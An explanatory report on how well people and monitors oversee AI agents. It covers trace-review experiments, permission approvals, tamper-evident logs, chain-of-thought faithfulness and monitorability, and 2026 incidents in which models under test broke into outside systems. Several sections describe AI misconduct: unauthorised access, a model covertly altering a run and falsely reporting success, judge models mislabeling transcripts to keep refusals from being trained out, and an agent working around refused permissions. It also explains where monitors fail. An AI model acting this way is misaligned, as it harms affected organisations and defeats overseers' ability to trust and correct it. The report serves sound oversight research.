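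| Measure | Original trace | New interface | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time taken when people found an error | 271 s | 230 s | −0.65 |
| Accuracy over all answers | 72.9% | 77.1% | 0.18 |
| Confidence when people missed an error (1 to 7) | 3.64 | 4.82 | 0.85 |

With only 12 people, all three effects are uncertain. The 95% confidence intervals for time and accuracy include zero, so the data are compatible with no effect. The interval for confidence, 0.01 to 1.88, barely excludes zero.

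The accuracy figures amount to 35 correct judgements out of 48 with the original trace and 37 with the new interface. According to the other published averages, people caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either interface, but they also rejected two right answers with the original trace and none with the new one. So the redesign saved time and avoided two false alarms, but people caught no more errors with it.

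With the original trace, people were less confident when they accepted a wrong answer than when they accepted a right one, averaging 3.64 compared with 5.05. With the new interface, the averages were 4.82 and 4.71. A buyer could have used low confidence to decide which approvals needed a second look with the original trace, but not with the new interface.

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that the green check marks contributed. The researchers had placed those marks by hand, based on the agent's own account in the trace, so a requirement that the trace wrongly recorded as met also appeared as met in the interface. A product that generated its check marks from the trace would have the same weakness.

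This is nearly a textbook case of false reassurance, though it rests on 11 missed errors per interface. The comparison may also be unfair to the redesign. Many participants used the browser to redo the task themselves, which would have helped them equally with either interface. Several said they would not do this in everyday life, especially for low-stakes tasks. If people at work barely open a long trace, an interface they do use could still help them catch more errors.

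### Silent defects in code

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) ran a larger experiment in which the researchers knew what errors the code contained. Thirty-six programmers completed six short Python tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, in two it had an obvious bug that made the automatic checks fail, and in two it had a silent defect that passed them. The instructions warned participants that the checks covered only basic functionality. Participants could read the code, run it on their own examples, edit it and question the agent.

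They fixed 28 (39%) of the 71 silent defects with a usable result. In one task, the program had to add up members' charges and refunds, but the defective code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example might not reveal the problem, but testing a charge followed by an equal refund would, because the total should be zero.

The researchers traced how far participants got with each silent defect in the two rounds of the experiment.

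| What participants did | Round 1 (36 defects) | Round 2 (35 defects) | Total (71) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checked anything beyond the required tests | 33 | 32 | 65 |
| Checked something relevant to the task's risks | 18 | 22 | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 15 | 20 | 35 |
| Recognised the defect from that evidence | 11 | 19 | 30 |
| Fixed the defect, by any route | 10 | 18 | 28 |

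Most of the losses came early. Participants nearly always checked something, but in 23 cases the check was only generic, such as asking the agent to "check" its own code. In five cases they misread evidence that was on the screen. At the shop, a generic check would be to open the trace of the television refund and see that every step succeeded. A relevant check would be to add up everything the agent had paid that customer.

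The 39% depends on which defects the researchers chose. Participants fixed 75% of the billing defects but only 8% of those in a timetable program that wrongly merged back-to-back classes. Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, though only six participants were beginners and seven were advanced. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. For a buyer, this suggests choosing reviewers who know the work, such as the shop's refund rules, over those who mainly know the tool.

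Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Some of that gap is probably time spent repairing the defect. But those who caught the defect also spent a larger share of their time not typing, 62% compared with 43%, which is consistent with reading and thinking. A buyer who judges reviewers by clicks or by the number of traces they close could therefore reward the wrong behaviour.

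### Did people learn to check better?

Participants fixed 27.8% of silent defects in the first round and 51.4% in the second. They were no more likely to check in the second round, but their checks were more often relevant and they interpreted the results better. After allowing for differences between tasks, the improvements in recognising and fixing defects were statistically significant, but the increase in relevant checks was not and could be due to chance.

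Participants saw the results of their first three tasks before starting the second round. One said that an unexpected failure had made them suspect a trap in the questions. The improvement may well have come from the feedback, but it may also have come from practice with the interface or a growing suspicion that the researchers were planting defects. Dissanayake and colleagues could not separate these causes because every participant got the feedback.

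If feedback caused the improvement, reviewers at work could improve too, but somebody would have to tell them what they had missed, and usually nobody knows when a failure is silent.

### Why visible failures worked

Participants easily found the faulty code when the automatic checks failed. A comment beside the failed check described the problem, so they did not need to suspect the agent or guess which requirement to test. The comment also came from outside the agent, which made it harder to explain away. Participants could not ignore the warning because the checks had to pass before they could hand in the task.

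The experiment does not show how much each of these features contributed. The obvious bugs were also cruder than the silent ones. Several made the program return nothing, which would be easier to spot even without a warning.

A visible failure may also make people more careful with the next task. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects (50%) that came immediately after a visible failure, but 1 of 11 (9.1%) when one correct task came in between. That one success might have been enough to restore their trust, much as steady reliability made people less watchful in the older experiments on complacency.

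That result should be read with caution because the 11 cases came from only six people. The tasks also differed between positions, although the gap remained after the researchers adjusted for difficulty. Overall, participants fixed about 39% of the silent defects that came before a round's visible failure and 40% of those that came after it. This comparison is also imperfect because everyone in round two had already seen a visible failure in round one.

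After a morning of payment timeouts, the shop's customer-service manager might read the next few traces more carefully than usual. If the split refund is among them, the manager has a better chance of catching it. By the afternoon, after a run of normal sessions, the manager may have gone back to reading traces with the usual level of care.

### Being sure and being right

Readers can compare the two teams' confidence ratings, but with caution, because the web study used a scale from 1 to 7 and the coding study used one from 1 to 5.

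| Setting | Errors caught or fixed | Confidence after success | Confidence after a miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web agent, original trace | 13 of 24 | 3.54 of 7 | 3.64 of 7 |
| Web agent, new interface | 13 of 24 | 4.23 of 7 | 4.82 of 7 |
| Coding agent, round 1 | 10 of 36 | 4.30 of 5 | 4.12 of 5 |
| Coding agent, round 2 | 18 of 35 | 4.22 of 5 | 3.94 of 5 |

In the web study, people were on average slightly more confident when they had missed an error than when they had caught one. In the coding study, they were slightly less confident when they had missed one, but the difference was too small to be of much use. In 34 of the 43 cases (79%) where participants failed to fix a silent defect, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5. A buyer who arranged a second review whenever the first reviewer gave a rating of 3 or below would therefore recheck only 9 of the 43.

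Feedback did not make participants' confidence more realistic either. Their average confidence rating on silent-defect tasks was 4.17 in the first round and 4.09 in the second, even though they had seen the results of their first three solutions between rounds.

Asking people how thoroughly they had checked was more informative. Their average rating was 4.14 out of 5 when they caught the defect and 3.49 when they missed it. The rating was mainly useful for comparing reviews by the same person, because people who generally rated themselves highly did not check more than others. Sixteen participants caught one silent defect and missed the other, and they rated their checking 0.93 points higher on the one they caught. Asking reviewers whether they checked a run more carefully than usual would probably tell a buyer more than asking whether they are sure.

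### What people do at work

In experiments, researchers tell people to check something. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) instead asked 17 developers how they supervise coding agents in their jobs. The developers rarely watched an agent while it worked, and when they looked at logs or reasoning, they mostly skimmed. They mainly checked after the agent had finished, and then they trusted its plan and passing tests, the shortcuts that Mitchell and colleagues describe. They also looked over summaries for anything odd, and they tended to trust the agent in areas they did not know well.

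The experiments show how these shortcuts can fail. Every silent defect in the coding study passed the automatic checks, and people accepted wrong answers from the web agent because its process looked reasonable. A developer who reads only the agent's closing summary has even less evidence. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) found that such summaries mentioned about one action in eleven.

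Still, Dhanorkar and colleagues do not regard the shortcuts as laziness. One developer read and approved every line of code meant for a larger system, because colleagues would rely on it. Another was happy to let an agent "run wild" on a prototype. This roughly follows the rule for worthwhile checks, since a mistake in a prototype does little harm. The developers also gave their agents small tasks, which made skimming less risky. The interviews took place in July and August 2025, and 12 of the 17 developers worked for the same company as the researchers, so other workplaces may differ.

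A later study gives some idea of how common these habits are. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115. Of those surveyed, 107 answered the questions about permission requests, which an agent makes before it runs a command, changes a file or opens a resource.

In the survey, 67% said they check an agent's reasoning, logs or sequence of actions, but 42% said they sometimes cut this short or skip it because of time pressure, tiredness or too much information. About 34% had become less careful about permission requests over time, and 21% approved requests by default. One interviewee with a delivery due in three hours described generating the code, testing that it worked and shipping it without reading it.

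These are self-reports, and Salerno and colleagues think the true share who have become less careful is probably higher. About 63% of respondents sometimes doubted that an agent was doing what it claimed, and 58% wanted lasting records or audit logs of its activity. Both answers make sense if people want logs mainly to investigate after something has gone wrong. A log can be very useful for that and still do little to help anyone notice the problem.

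### From mistakes to unauthorised actions

The errors in both sets of experiments were ordinary mistakes, not attempts by an agent to work around a rule or hide something. One of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees had an experience closer to that. After the interviewee refused several of an agent's requests, the agent stopped asking and tried another approach. The interviewee could not tell whether the new approach respected the limits.

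*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a direct test of whether people stop actions they never asked for. In it, 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. The agent's assigned task did not call for seven actions, including reading private messages, buying a $25 airport lounge pass and permanently deleting an old work timesheet.

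One group of 34 people had to approve or refuse every action, and they approved 40% of the unauthorised ones. Some of these approvals are understandable. For example, most people let the agent call the airport and confirm a flight, which many travellers would welcome. But the group also approved 32% of the other unauthorised actions.

Another group set standing rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and private data. They set most rules to "ask", and when the agent asked, they approved two-thirds of the unauthorised actions. This group stopped fewer unauthorised actions than the group that decided on each action individually. Participants reported a strong sense of control under every design Yan tested, with no reliable difference between designs.

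People in the simulation weren't risking their own money or data, so they may have been more permissive than they would be in real life. But their job was also easier than a dashboard reviewer's in some ways, because the agent described each action in plain language and waited for an answer. The shop's manager would have to spot the split refund afterwards, from three payments that each look permissible. None of these experiments tested an agent that disguised its actions, which would be even harder to catch.

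### From one user to a whole fleet

Most of the people in these studies were users checking a task they had set themselves or that the researchers had asked them to treat as their own. They knew what a good result should look like. An IT administrator who supervises agents for several departments often doesn't know what each user wanted or which local rules apply. The administrator has some advantages, such as time set aside for the job and a chance to see the same fault repeatedly. But the advanced programmers' better results suggest that people who know less about the work would catch fewer errors. None of the studies tested administrators or an enterprise dashboard.

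Short traces may help buyers. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 86 deployed agent systems, in which 68% ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened. A ten-step trace is much easier to read than the long records that tired Magentic-UI's users. The same study found that 74% of the systems relied mainly on human evaluation, so the limits of human reviewers affect most of these deployments.

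High volume makes errors harder for the buyer to catch. Participants reviewed one finished task at a time, and half of the web agent's answers in the judging study with the redesigned interface were wrong. The shop has 10,000 sessions a month, of which perhaps 1% fail silently, and people miss a larger share of failures when failures are rare. At five minutes per trace, reading every trace would take 833 hours a month, the work of about five full-time employees.

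If the manager instead reads 200 traces chosen at random, they will contain about two of the month's 100 silent failures. At the 54% detection rate from the web study, the manager will catch about one.

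## Does the record show what the agent actually did?

On 28 March 1979, a relief valve at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania opened to let off pressure and then failed to close, so the reactor began to lose coolant. The control room had a light for this valve, installed because the same valve had stuck open a year earlier. In October, the President's Commission on the accident reported that the light showed only that the control system had sent the signal to close, not whether the valve had moved.

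According to the news site BTW Media, the operators took about two hours and 22 minutes to stop the leak, although hot drain pipes, rising radiation and falling coolant pressure were all signs of it. The Institution of Chemical Engineers' *Three Mile Island incident summary* lists the missing position indicator among the root causes and calls the "command to close" signal an inadequate substitute.

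A log entry that reads "refund issued" may show only that the agent sent a request, not whether the refund went through. Oversight starts with what is recorded, so if the outcome is missing from the trace, a manager can't find it by reading more carefully.

### Who writes the record

A trace usually mixes text from four sources, and a dashboard may present them all in the same style.

| Source | Example at the shop | What can go wrong | What can check it |
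|---|---|---|---|
| Events captured by the surrounding software | A $130 refund request, the payment service's reply and the time | It shows the request but not the result, or misses a tool that nobody connected to the log | The payment service's own records |
| The agent's status report | "I have refunded your kettle" | It leaves out or misstates actions | Captured events and outside records |
| The agent's stated reasoning | "The item is within the return period" | It leaves out what influenced the decision, or nobody can follow it | Nothing directly, though experiments can test it |
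| A summary by another model | "The agent checked the policy and issued a refund" | It drops or distorts parts of the original | The full text, if the buyer can get it |

Captured events are usually the best evidence of what happened, because the agent does not write them. That advantage disappears if the agent can edit the log or the software that produces it, as a coding agent with broad permissions on someone's laptop might be able to. Captured events are also weak evidence of why the agent acted.

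Status reports are weaker evidence of what the agent did. The web agent's log, for example, listed an item that wasn't in the shopping cart. A report can also mislead without saying anything false, if it mentions only one action in eleven.

### One refund in three records

Suppose a customer returns the $30 kettle. The agent reports what it did, the payment system records the request it receives, and the customer's bank records the money that arrives. The table compares a correct refund with several failures.

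| What happened | Agent's report | Payment system | Customer's bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| The refund was correct | $30 refunded | $30 accepted | $30 credited |
| The agent picked the coffee machine by mistake | $30 refunded | $130 accepted | $130 credited |
| The agent never sent the request | $30 refunded | No entry | No credit |
| The customer had closed the card account | $30 refunded | $30 accepted | Credit refused |
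| The agent split the $600 television refund | $600 refunded | Three payments of $200 accepted | Three payments of $200 credited |

Comparing the agent's report with the payment system would expose the wrong item and the missing request. Only the bank's record shows that the account was closed. The shop can't see a customer's bank account, but it can check its own bank statement for returned refunds. That check takes days, so it helps the shop correct the failure but not prevent it.

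If the agent had reported the coffee-machine refund as $130, all three records would have matched. The shop would then have needed a fourth record, such as the warehouse's note of which item came back. In the television case, the records match because they are all accurate, and the shop can detect the violation only from the total paid to the customer.

These comparisons work only if the records come from separate sources. If the dashboard fills its "payment status" column from the agent's report, the column and the report will always agree, and a reviewer may mistake that agreement for confirmation.

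### Does stated reasoning show what drove the answer?

There is no bank statement for reasoning. Many current models write out a chain of thought, which is working text that comes before an answer or action. Researchers call it faithful if it mentions the things that really influenced the model. One common way to test this is to plant an influence and see whether the reasoning mentions it:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
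2. Ask again with a hint that points to a wrong option, such as a remark that a Stanford professor prefers it.
3. Keep the cases where the model switches to the hinted option.
4. Count how often its reasoning acknowledges the hint.

Chen and colleagues ran this kind of test in 2025 with six types of hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning acknowledged the hint in 25% of the cases where it changed the answer, and DeepSeek-R1's in 39%. Unfaithful reasoning tended to be longer than faithful reasoning, so reviewers can't infer from an explanation's length that it is complete.

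*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) extended the test to 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. In 10,276 cases where a text hint changed the answer, the reasoning acknowledged the hint 69.7% of the time. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and larger models were not reliably better. Models acknowledged 79.4% of hints that claimed to come from a stolen answer key, but only 35.5% of hints that claimed the model had chosen the same answer in an earlier conversation. If the shop's agent behaves similarly, its reasoning may often leave out the influence of a customer who insists that "you approved this last time".

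Young found that DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged the hints in 74.8% of cases, while the other study found 39%. Young used more explicit hints and a broader criterion for an acknowledgement, and the model may have changed between the studies. The scoring method also matters, since two methods applied to the same 10,276 cases gave 69.7% and 82.6%. These percentages depend heavily on the test, so a buyer can't use any of them as the probability that an agent's explanation is complete.

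There is also a problem with the logic of the test. As *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) points out, a model might have given the hinted answer without the hint, in which case its reasoning had nothing to disclose. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, deal with this by asking each question 30 times with the intervention and 30 times without it. If p₁ is the share of hinted answers with the hint and p₀ the share without it, then the share of hinted answers that the hint accounts for is

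```
(p₁ − p₀) / p₁
```

If a model gives the hinted answer 40% of the time with the hint and 10% without it, the hint accounts for 75% of the answers in the first group, and the model would probably have given the other 25% anyway. Young compared each hinted answer with a single unhinted one, which removes some of these cases but probably not all.

Most of these tests use wrong hints, which may make models look more faithful than they are. *Hint-based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work* reports, across more than 20 models, that reasoning is more faithful about wrong hints than about correct ones. Models may therefore be less likely to mention an influence when it leads to a good result. This matters less for catching a current failure than for understanding why the agent usually succeeds and whether it will keep succeeding when circumstances change.

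The agent's messages to the customer are even less informative than its reasoning. In a rough keyword count, Young found that the hint appeared in the reasoning about 87.5% of the time and in the final answer about 28.6%. For OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. A buyer that stores conversations but not reasoning could lose most of this evidence.

### Incomplete reasoning can still expose misconduct

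To catch misbehaviour, a monitor needs only the fact that reveals it, not everything that influenced the agent. Guan and colleagues therefore prefer to measure monitorability, meaning whether a monitor can predict some property of the agent's behaviour from what it can see. For example, if a model multiplies two long numbers without writing down that 2 × 2 = 4, anyone who knows some arithmetic can still follow the work. Monitoring fails when the important fact is missing or when the monitor can't understand the text.

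We have good reason to expect the important fact to appear fairly often in an agent's written reasoning. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) argues that models need written reasoning as working memory for hard enough tasks, and tend to write their reasoning down even when they don't need to. Misbehaving models have written phrases as plain as "Let's hack". If the refund agent wrote that three payments would avoid the wait for approval, a reviewer who read that line would have much better evidence than three green checks.

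OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) used 13 evaluations in 24 environments to compare AI monitors that read the chain of thought with monitors that saw only actions and outputs. The monitors that read the chain of thought did substantially better in almost every setting. This is a strong argument for recording reasoning where possible, although busy managers may read it far less carefully than AI monitors do.

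Reasoning that looks innocent is weaker evidence. Suppose that 1% of runs break a rule, and that the reasoning looks suspicious in 70% of those runs and in none of the others. After reading an innocent-looking trace, the reviewer can lower the estimated chance of a violation from 1% to about 0.3%. If the reasoning looks suspicious in only 25% of the runs that break a rule, the estimate falls only to about 0.75%. Korbak and colleagues warn that monitoring a model's written reasoning can create a false sense of safety, because the model may do the harmful part of its reasoning without writing it down.

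They also warned that monitorability could decline as developers change how they train and build models. OpenAI had found that its earlier reasoning models struggled to control their chains of thought, even when told that someone was monitoring them. That result no longer holds for the newest models. According to Forkast, a technology news site, OpenAI's measure of this control rose from 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 60.9% for GPT-6 Astra, which came out in September 2026. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the model card on a "substantial decrease" in monitorability compared with previous models. According to the system card passage in *Astra is hard to monitor*, Astra's reasoning contains less incriminating information about its misbehaviour.

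OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions, and that the evidence of evasion came largely from tests that instructed the model to evade monitoring. Even so, a buyer that switches to a newer model could have fewer violations but a worse chance of seeing the ones that remain. Either change could reduce the number of suspicious traces, and the buyer couldn't tell from the count alone which one had.

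### What buyers get to read

Most of this research assumes access to the raw chain of thought, which the largest vendors do not sell.

| Model | What the buyer can read |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's Claude | A summary at most; recent models return no reasoning text by default |
| OpenAI's GPT models, through its API | A summary, if the buyer asks for one |
| Google's Gemini | A summary |
| Open-weight reasoning models, such as DeepSeek-R1 | The full text, if the buyer's software stores it |

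Anthropic's developer documentation page *Thinking* states that no setting returns the raw text of a model's reasoning and that a different model writes the summary. Anthropic gives preventing misuse as the reason. OpenAI also keeps the raw text hidden in its API. The entry for Gemini comes from *Hint-based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work*, which had to judge the newest Claude models and all GPT and Gemini models on their summaries. A company that builds a dashboard on these models can display only what the model vendor sends it.

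Raw reasoning text could become less informative if buyers demand to see it. Korbak and colleagues decline to recommend showing it to users because developers might come under pressure to train the reasoning to look safe.

Anthropic says its reasoning summaries keep the key ideas. *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (2026) found that displayed summaries were about a fifth as long as the hidden reasoning and that some misrepresented it, for instance by presenting a tentative recollection as a definite value. Most of what the summaries omit may be repetition, but a reviewer who sees only the summary can't check.

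Research on summaries of ordinary documents also gives some reason for caution about AI summaries. In *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026), human summaries were more faithful to the source than those of five models in 68% of comparisons, where 50% would mean no difference. Agent logs could be easier or harder to summarise than those documents.

Sometimes the summary is missing. In *'concise' reasoning summary returns null since March 27*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a respondent reproduced a fault that made one type of summary come back empty on three GPT-5 models. An empty reasoning field might therefore mean that the model did not reason before it acted, that the vendor hid the text, or that the software failed. Unless the dashboard labels these cases differently, a reviewer could assume the task was too simple to need reasoning when the reasoning was just missing from the record.

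### False reports of success

The gaps described so far are mostly omissions, but an agent can also give a misleading report of what it did. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes et al., 2026) describes a simulation in which a model altered a run without permission and then reported that the run had completed successfully.

That model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, intervened covertly in 11 of 20 runs. Kimi K2.6 did so in 1 of 20, and the ten other models never did in 200 combined runs. Open interference was much more common. Gemini disclosed eight more interventions, and every other model overrode its instructions in some runs but told the team about it.

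The researchers searched for a scenario that would produce misconduct and refined it against a few models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, so these counts don't estimate how often agents deceive their users at work. Gemini also wrote in 12 of its 20 runs that the situation might be a test. A count of zero doesn't rule out a fairly high rate of misconduct, because 20 runs of one model, like 20 traces, is a small sample. But the result shows that a current model can produce a false record of success without anyone telling it to deceive.

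In the case that Lynch and colleagues describe most fully, the model admitted making the change when the project lead asked whether the summary had left any out. Asking takes little effort, and a specific question ("Did you make more than one payment on this order?") leaves less room for omission than a request for a summary.

A denial from the agent would prove much less than an admission. OpenAI's 2025 evaluations found that follow-up questions made models easier to monitor, but less so when the monitor saw only the answers and not the new reasoning behind them. For payments, the shop should check the payment system instead.

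Labels written by a second model can also be false. In another of Lynch and colleagues' experiments, judge models labeled transcripts in which an agent had refused an instruction. When told that a truthful label would help train such refusals out of future models, five Claude judges gave the wrong label in 62% to 86% of cases. Claude Opus 4.8's error rate fell from 74% to 3% on the same transcripts when the prompt reversed that consequence. The researchers had chosen refusals that Claude models tend to treat as morally important, so labels for ordinary refunds may not have this problem. Stricter definitions also reduced the error rates considerably. Even so, a reviewer should treat such a label as another model's claim about the run and keep the transcript.

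### What a tamper-evident log protects

Someone can also change an accurate record later. A tamper-evident log makes such changes detectable with a hash function, which turns any text into a short code of fixed length, often called a fingerprint. The same text always produces the same fingerprint, but changing even one digit produces a different one. Cryptographers design these functions so that nobody can feasibly find a second text with the same fingerprint.

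In a hash chain, each fingerprint depends on the one before it:

```
h₁ = H(start, entry 1)
h₂ = H(h₁, entry 2)
h₃ = H(h₂, entry 3)
```

Here H is the hash function and "start" is a fixed value that everyone knows. The process works as follows:

1. The logging software writes the first entry and calculates h₁.
2. It combines h₁ with the second entry to calculate h₂, and continues in the same way for every later entry.
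3. At regular intervals, it sends the latest fingerprint to someone outside its control, such as an auditor.
4. To check the log, a reviewer recalculates the whole chain and compares the result with the auditor's copy.

Suppose entry 2 records the $130 refund, and an employee later changes it to $30. The recalculated h₂ no longer matches the recorded one, and neither does any fingerprint after it. An employee who controls the whole log could recalculate them all and produce a consistent chain, but its fingerprint would differ from the one the auditor holds. Without that outside copy, the chain gives little protection against whoever runs the log. Entries written since the last copy can still be changed without detection, so sending the auditor a fingerprint every hour protects more than sending one every month.

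A hash chain can't make an entry true, because the hash function works on whatever text it receives. If the agent reports a $30 refund that it never made and the software logs that report, the false entry gets a valid fingerprint and the log passes every later integrity check. Similarly, a hash chain at Three Mile Island would have preserved the record of the signal to close the valve, but it would not have shown that the valve was still open.

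The chain doesn't detect omissions either. If the agent issues a refund through a connection that the software doesn't capture, the software has no entry to fingerprint, and the chain joins the entries on either side without a gap. Numbering the entries doesn't help, because the software numbers only the ones it writes. To find a missing refund, the shop needs a record from outside the logging system. If the payment service's statement lists 412 refunds for the month and the log contains 409, someone has to identify the three that weren't logged.

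## When agents misbehaved in practice, did the logs reveal it?

On four occasions in 2026, Claude models that Anthropic was testing gained unauthorised access to outside organisations' computer systems. One of the incidents went unnoticed for about seven months, even though Anthropic had transcripts of the runs and the models did not try to hide what they had done.

All four incidents happened in security exercises of a kind Anthropic runs before releasing a model. An outside company, Irregular, built the exercises. The instructions told each model that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) covers the first three incidents. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) dates those three to between April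 and July. A longer Anthropic assessment, published in September, adds the fourth.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| January | An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 gains access to outside systems |
| April to July | Three other models do the same, in six runs |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses that its models broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models |
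| 23 July | Anthropic begins to review 141,006 of its own runs and stops its security evaluations |
| 24 July | Anthropic identifies three incidents |
| 27 July | Anthropic notifies Irregular and the three affected organisations |
| August | Anthropic finds the January incident in transcripts that the July review had missed |
| 9 September | Anthropic reports a search of about 481 million transcripts, which found no further cases as severe |

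The logs had recorded incidents dating back as far as April, but Anthropic had no reason to look for them until a competitor's disclosure. Once it looked, it found them in one day. The first two affected organisations it reached hadn't noticed anything either, so a buyer can't assume that whoever an agent harms will complain.

The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, uses this history to challenge the company's argument that its monitoring would reveal seriously misbehaving models. He asks how sure Anthropic can be that it would notice other incidents if it missed these until OpenAI's disclosure. The objection is fair, although thezvi treats all 141,006 runs as having had open internet access, whereas Anthropic reviewed them because they could have had it.

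Before July, Anthropic monitored some high-risk evaluations, a few of them in real time. For the rest, it generally ran automated reviews on a sample of transcripts afterwards, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Sampling is a poor way to find misbehaviour this rare. Six of the 141,006 runs were bad, so a random 10% sample would have had a 47% chance of including at least one, and the reviewing software would still have had to recognise it. A person reading 300 random transcripts would have had a 1.3% chance of seeing one.

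### What the first search left out

The July review relied on an AI agent to search the transcripts because there were so many and Anthropic wanted to disclose quickly. The search missed a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. Anthropic came across that set in August while assembling files for METR, an independent AI evaluation organisation that had agreed to investigate.

The July figure of three incidents in 141,006 runs was therefore correct for the runs reviewed but wrong as a total. A follow-up letter from US Rep. Casar's office had asked Anthropic which period, models and types of evaluation those runs covered, and whether there had been any other incidents. Buyers could ask similar questions about any reassuring count on a dashboard.

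The second search was far wider and had two stages. Software first scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses. It flagged 9.2 million of them, or 1.9%, for Claude to review. A person working full time would have needed about 380 years to read the flagged transcripts at five minutes each.

This search found all four known incidents again, which is encouraging but weaker evidence than it looks. A method that catches only half of such incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time (0.5⁴). Anthropic also designed the search after it knew what the four looked like. A failure with no trace of internet access would not have reached the second stage. A similar search at the shop might look for refunds above $200 and miss three payments of exactly $200.

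### The models' own account

Anthropic also changed its interpretation of the transcripts. In July it described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. The models had written that they were in a simulation. Their instructions supported that belief, which Anthropic called arguably reasonable.

In September, Anthropic withdrew that reading and wrote that it should not have made such strong claims "based solely on what Claude said it believed". The transcripts had not changed in the meantime, but the company had run experiments on them:

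- It restarted Claude Mythos 5, the model in the most serious incident, from points in the middle of the run, with clearer evidence that the systems were real. The model became more likely to mention possible harm, but its actions hardly changed until the evidence was unambiguous.
- It showed fresh copies of the same model individual results from the run without the preceding conversation. They were much more likely to recognise a real system than the model had been during the incident.
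- It restarted an internal research model that had stopped its attack after realising that the target was real. On most of the new attempts, the model carried on.

Anthropic concluded that the models had been reckless and had shown what it calls biased reasoning by interpreting evidence in ways that justified continuing. Claude Opus 4.7's case was simpler because the model had written that its target was a real company and assumed that the exercise included it.

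Anthropic's researchers had the complete reasoning text, but the conclusion they first drew from it was too favourable. That conclusion had some basis, since the instructions were false, and Anthropic still believes that none of this would have happened if the exercises had been properly sealed off. A reviewer who finds "this is only a test" in a trace should check where the action actually went.

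The research model's case shows another limit of logs. In July, Anthropic was somewhat reassured that its most recent model had stopped unprompted. The log was accurate about that run, but it could not show that the same model would usually have continued in the same position.

### Which monitors would have caught the incidents?

Anthropic later ran several of its monitors over the transcripts of the first three incidents. The percentages below are shares of each model's turns or actions, so they don't measure the chance of catching an incident.

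| Monitor | Opus 4.7 | Mythos 5 | Internal research model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking filters used on released models: turns flagged | Over 40% | Over 40% | Over 40% |
| Auto mode, a check before each action: actions denied | 55% | 66% | 7% |
| Offline monitor, a review afterwards: actions flagged | About 50% | About 1% | Enough to flag the incident, but only because the model wrote about the harm |

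The hacking filters would have blocked all three incidents, since one flagged turn is enough to end a session. But they flag almost anything that resembles an attack, including the instructions for a legitimate exercise, so Anthropic leaves them off in security evaluations. Buyers face a milder version of this choice when a strict alert interrupts too much normal work.

Auto mode, part of Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, denies actions that break its rules, tells the agent why, and lets it try something else. Anthropic expects that auto mode would have stopped the harm in the Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5 incidents, although Mythos 5 often responded to a denial by trying something similar. It would mostly not have stopped the research model. Anthropic suspects that this run looked too much like an ordinary exercise, which the monitor had instructions to permit. A monitor could miss the shop's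 split refund for the same reason, since it looks like three ordinary refunds.

After three denials in a row, auto mode asks the user whether to go ahead. Anthropic thinks it unlikely that the incidents could have happened without the user knowing. That may be right, but users who know about an action may still approve it, as people in Yan's simulation often did when the agent asked.

The offline monitor is an AI model that reads transcripts after the event, so it is the closest of the three to a dashboard's risk flag. It would probably have missed the Mythos 5 incident, the one that concerned Anthropic most. Mythos 5's reasoning described the environment as simulated, and the monitor relied on that description. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left only the instructions, actions and results, the monitor flagged about 50% of the actions, up from about 1%.

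Access to a model's reasoning usually helped the monitors in OpenAI's tests. Here, it led the monitor to miss one incident but helped it catch another, which the monitor would probably have missed if the research model had not written about the damage. Running the monitor both with and without the reasoning would apparently have caught all three incidents, but someone would have had more flags to check.

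Anthropic has since built live monitors that block attempts to escape a test environment, end the task and alert a person. It reports that they reliably catch the behaviour in these incidents, but because it built them in response to the incidents, this is an easier and less informative test than the older monitors faced.

Reviewers can also mishandle a correct flag. Anthropic uses automated monitors to look for faults in the environments where it trains its models, such as tasks that a model can complete only by cheating. By spring 2026, the monitors were flagging problems faster than people could deal with them. In some cases, reviewers dismissed correct flags as false alarms, and the faulty environments stayed in use for longer. These reviewers were specialists working on a problem that Anthropic considered important, so an administrator with hundreds of agents is unlikely to do better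 with a similar queue.

### When the logging is off too

Anthropic had transcripts, but in another case, a single setting disabled both a safeguard and the record that would have shown the safeguard was off.

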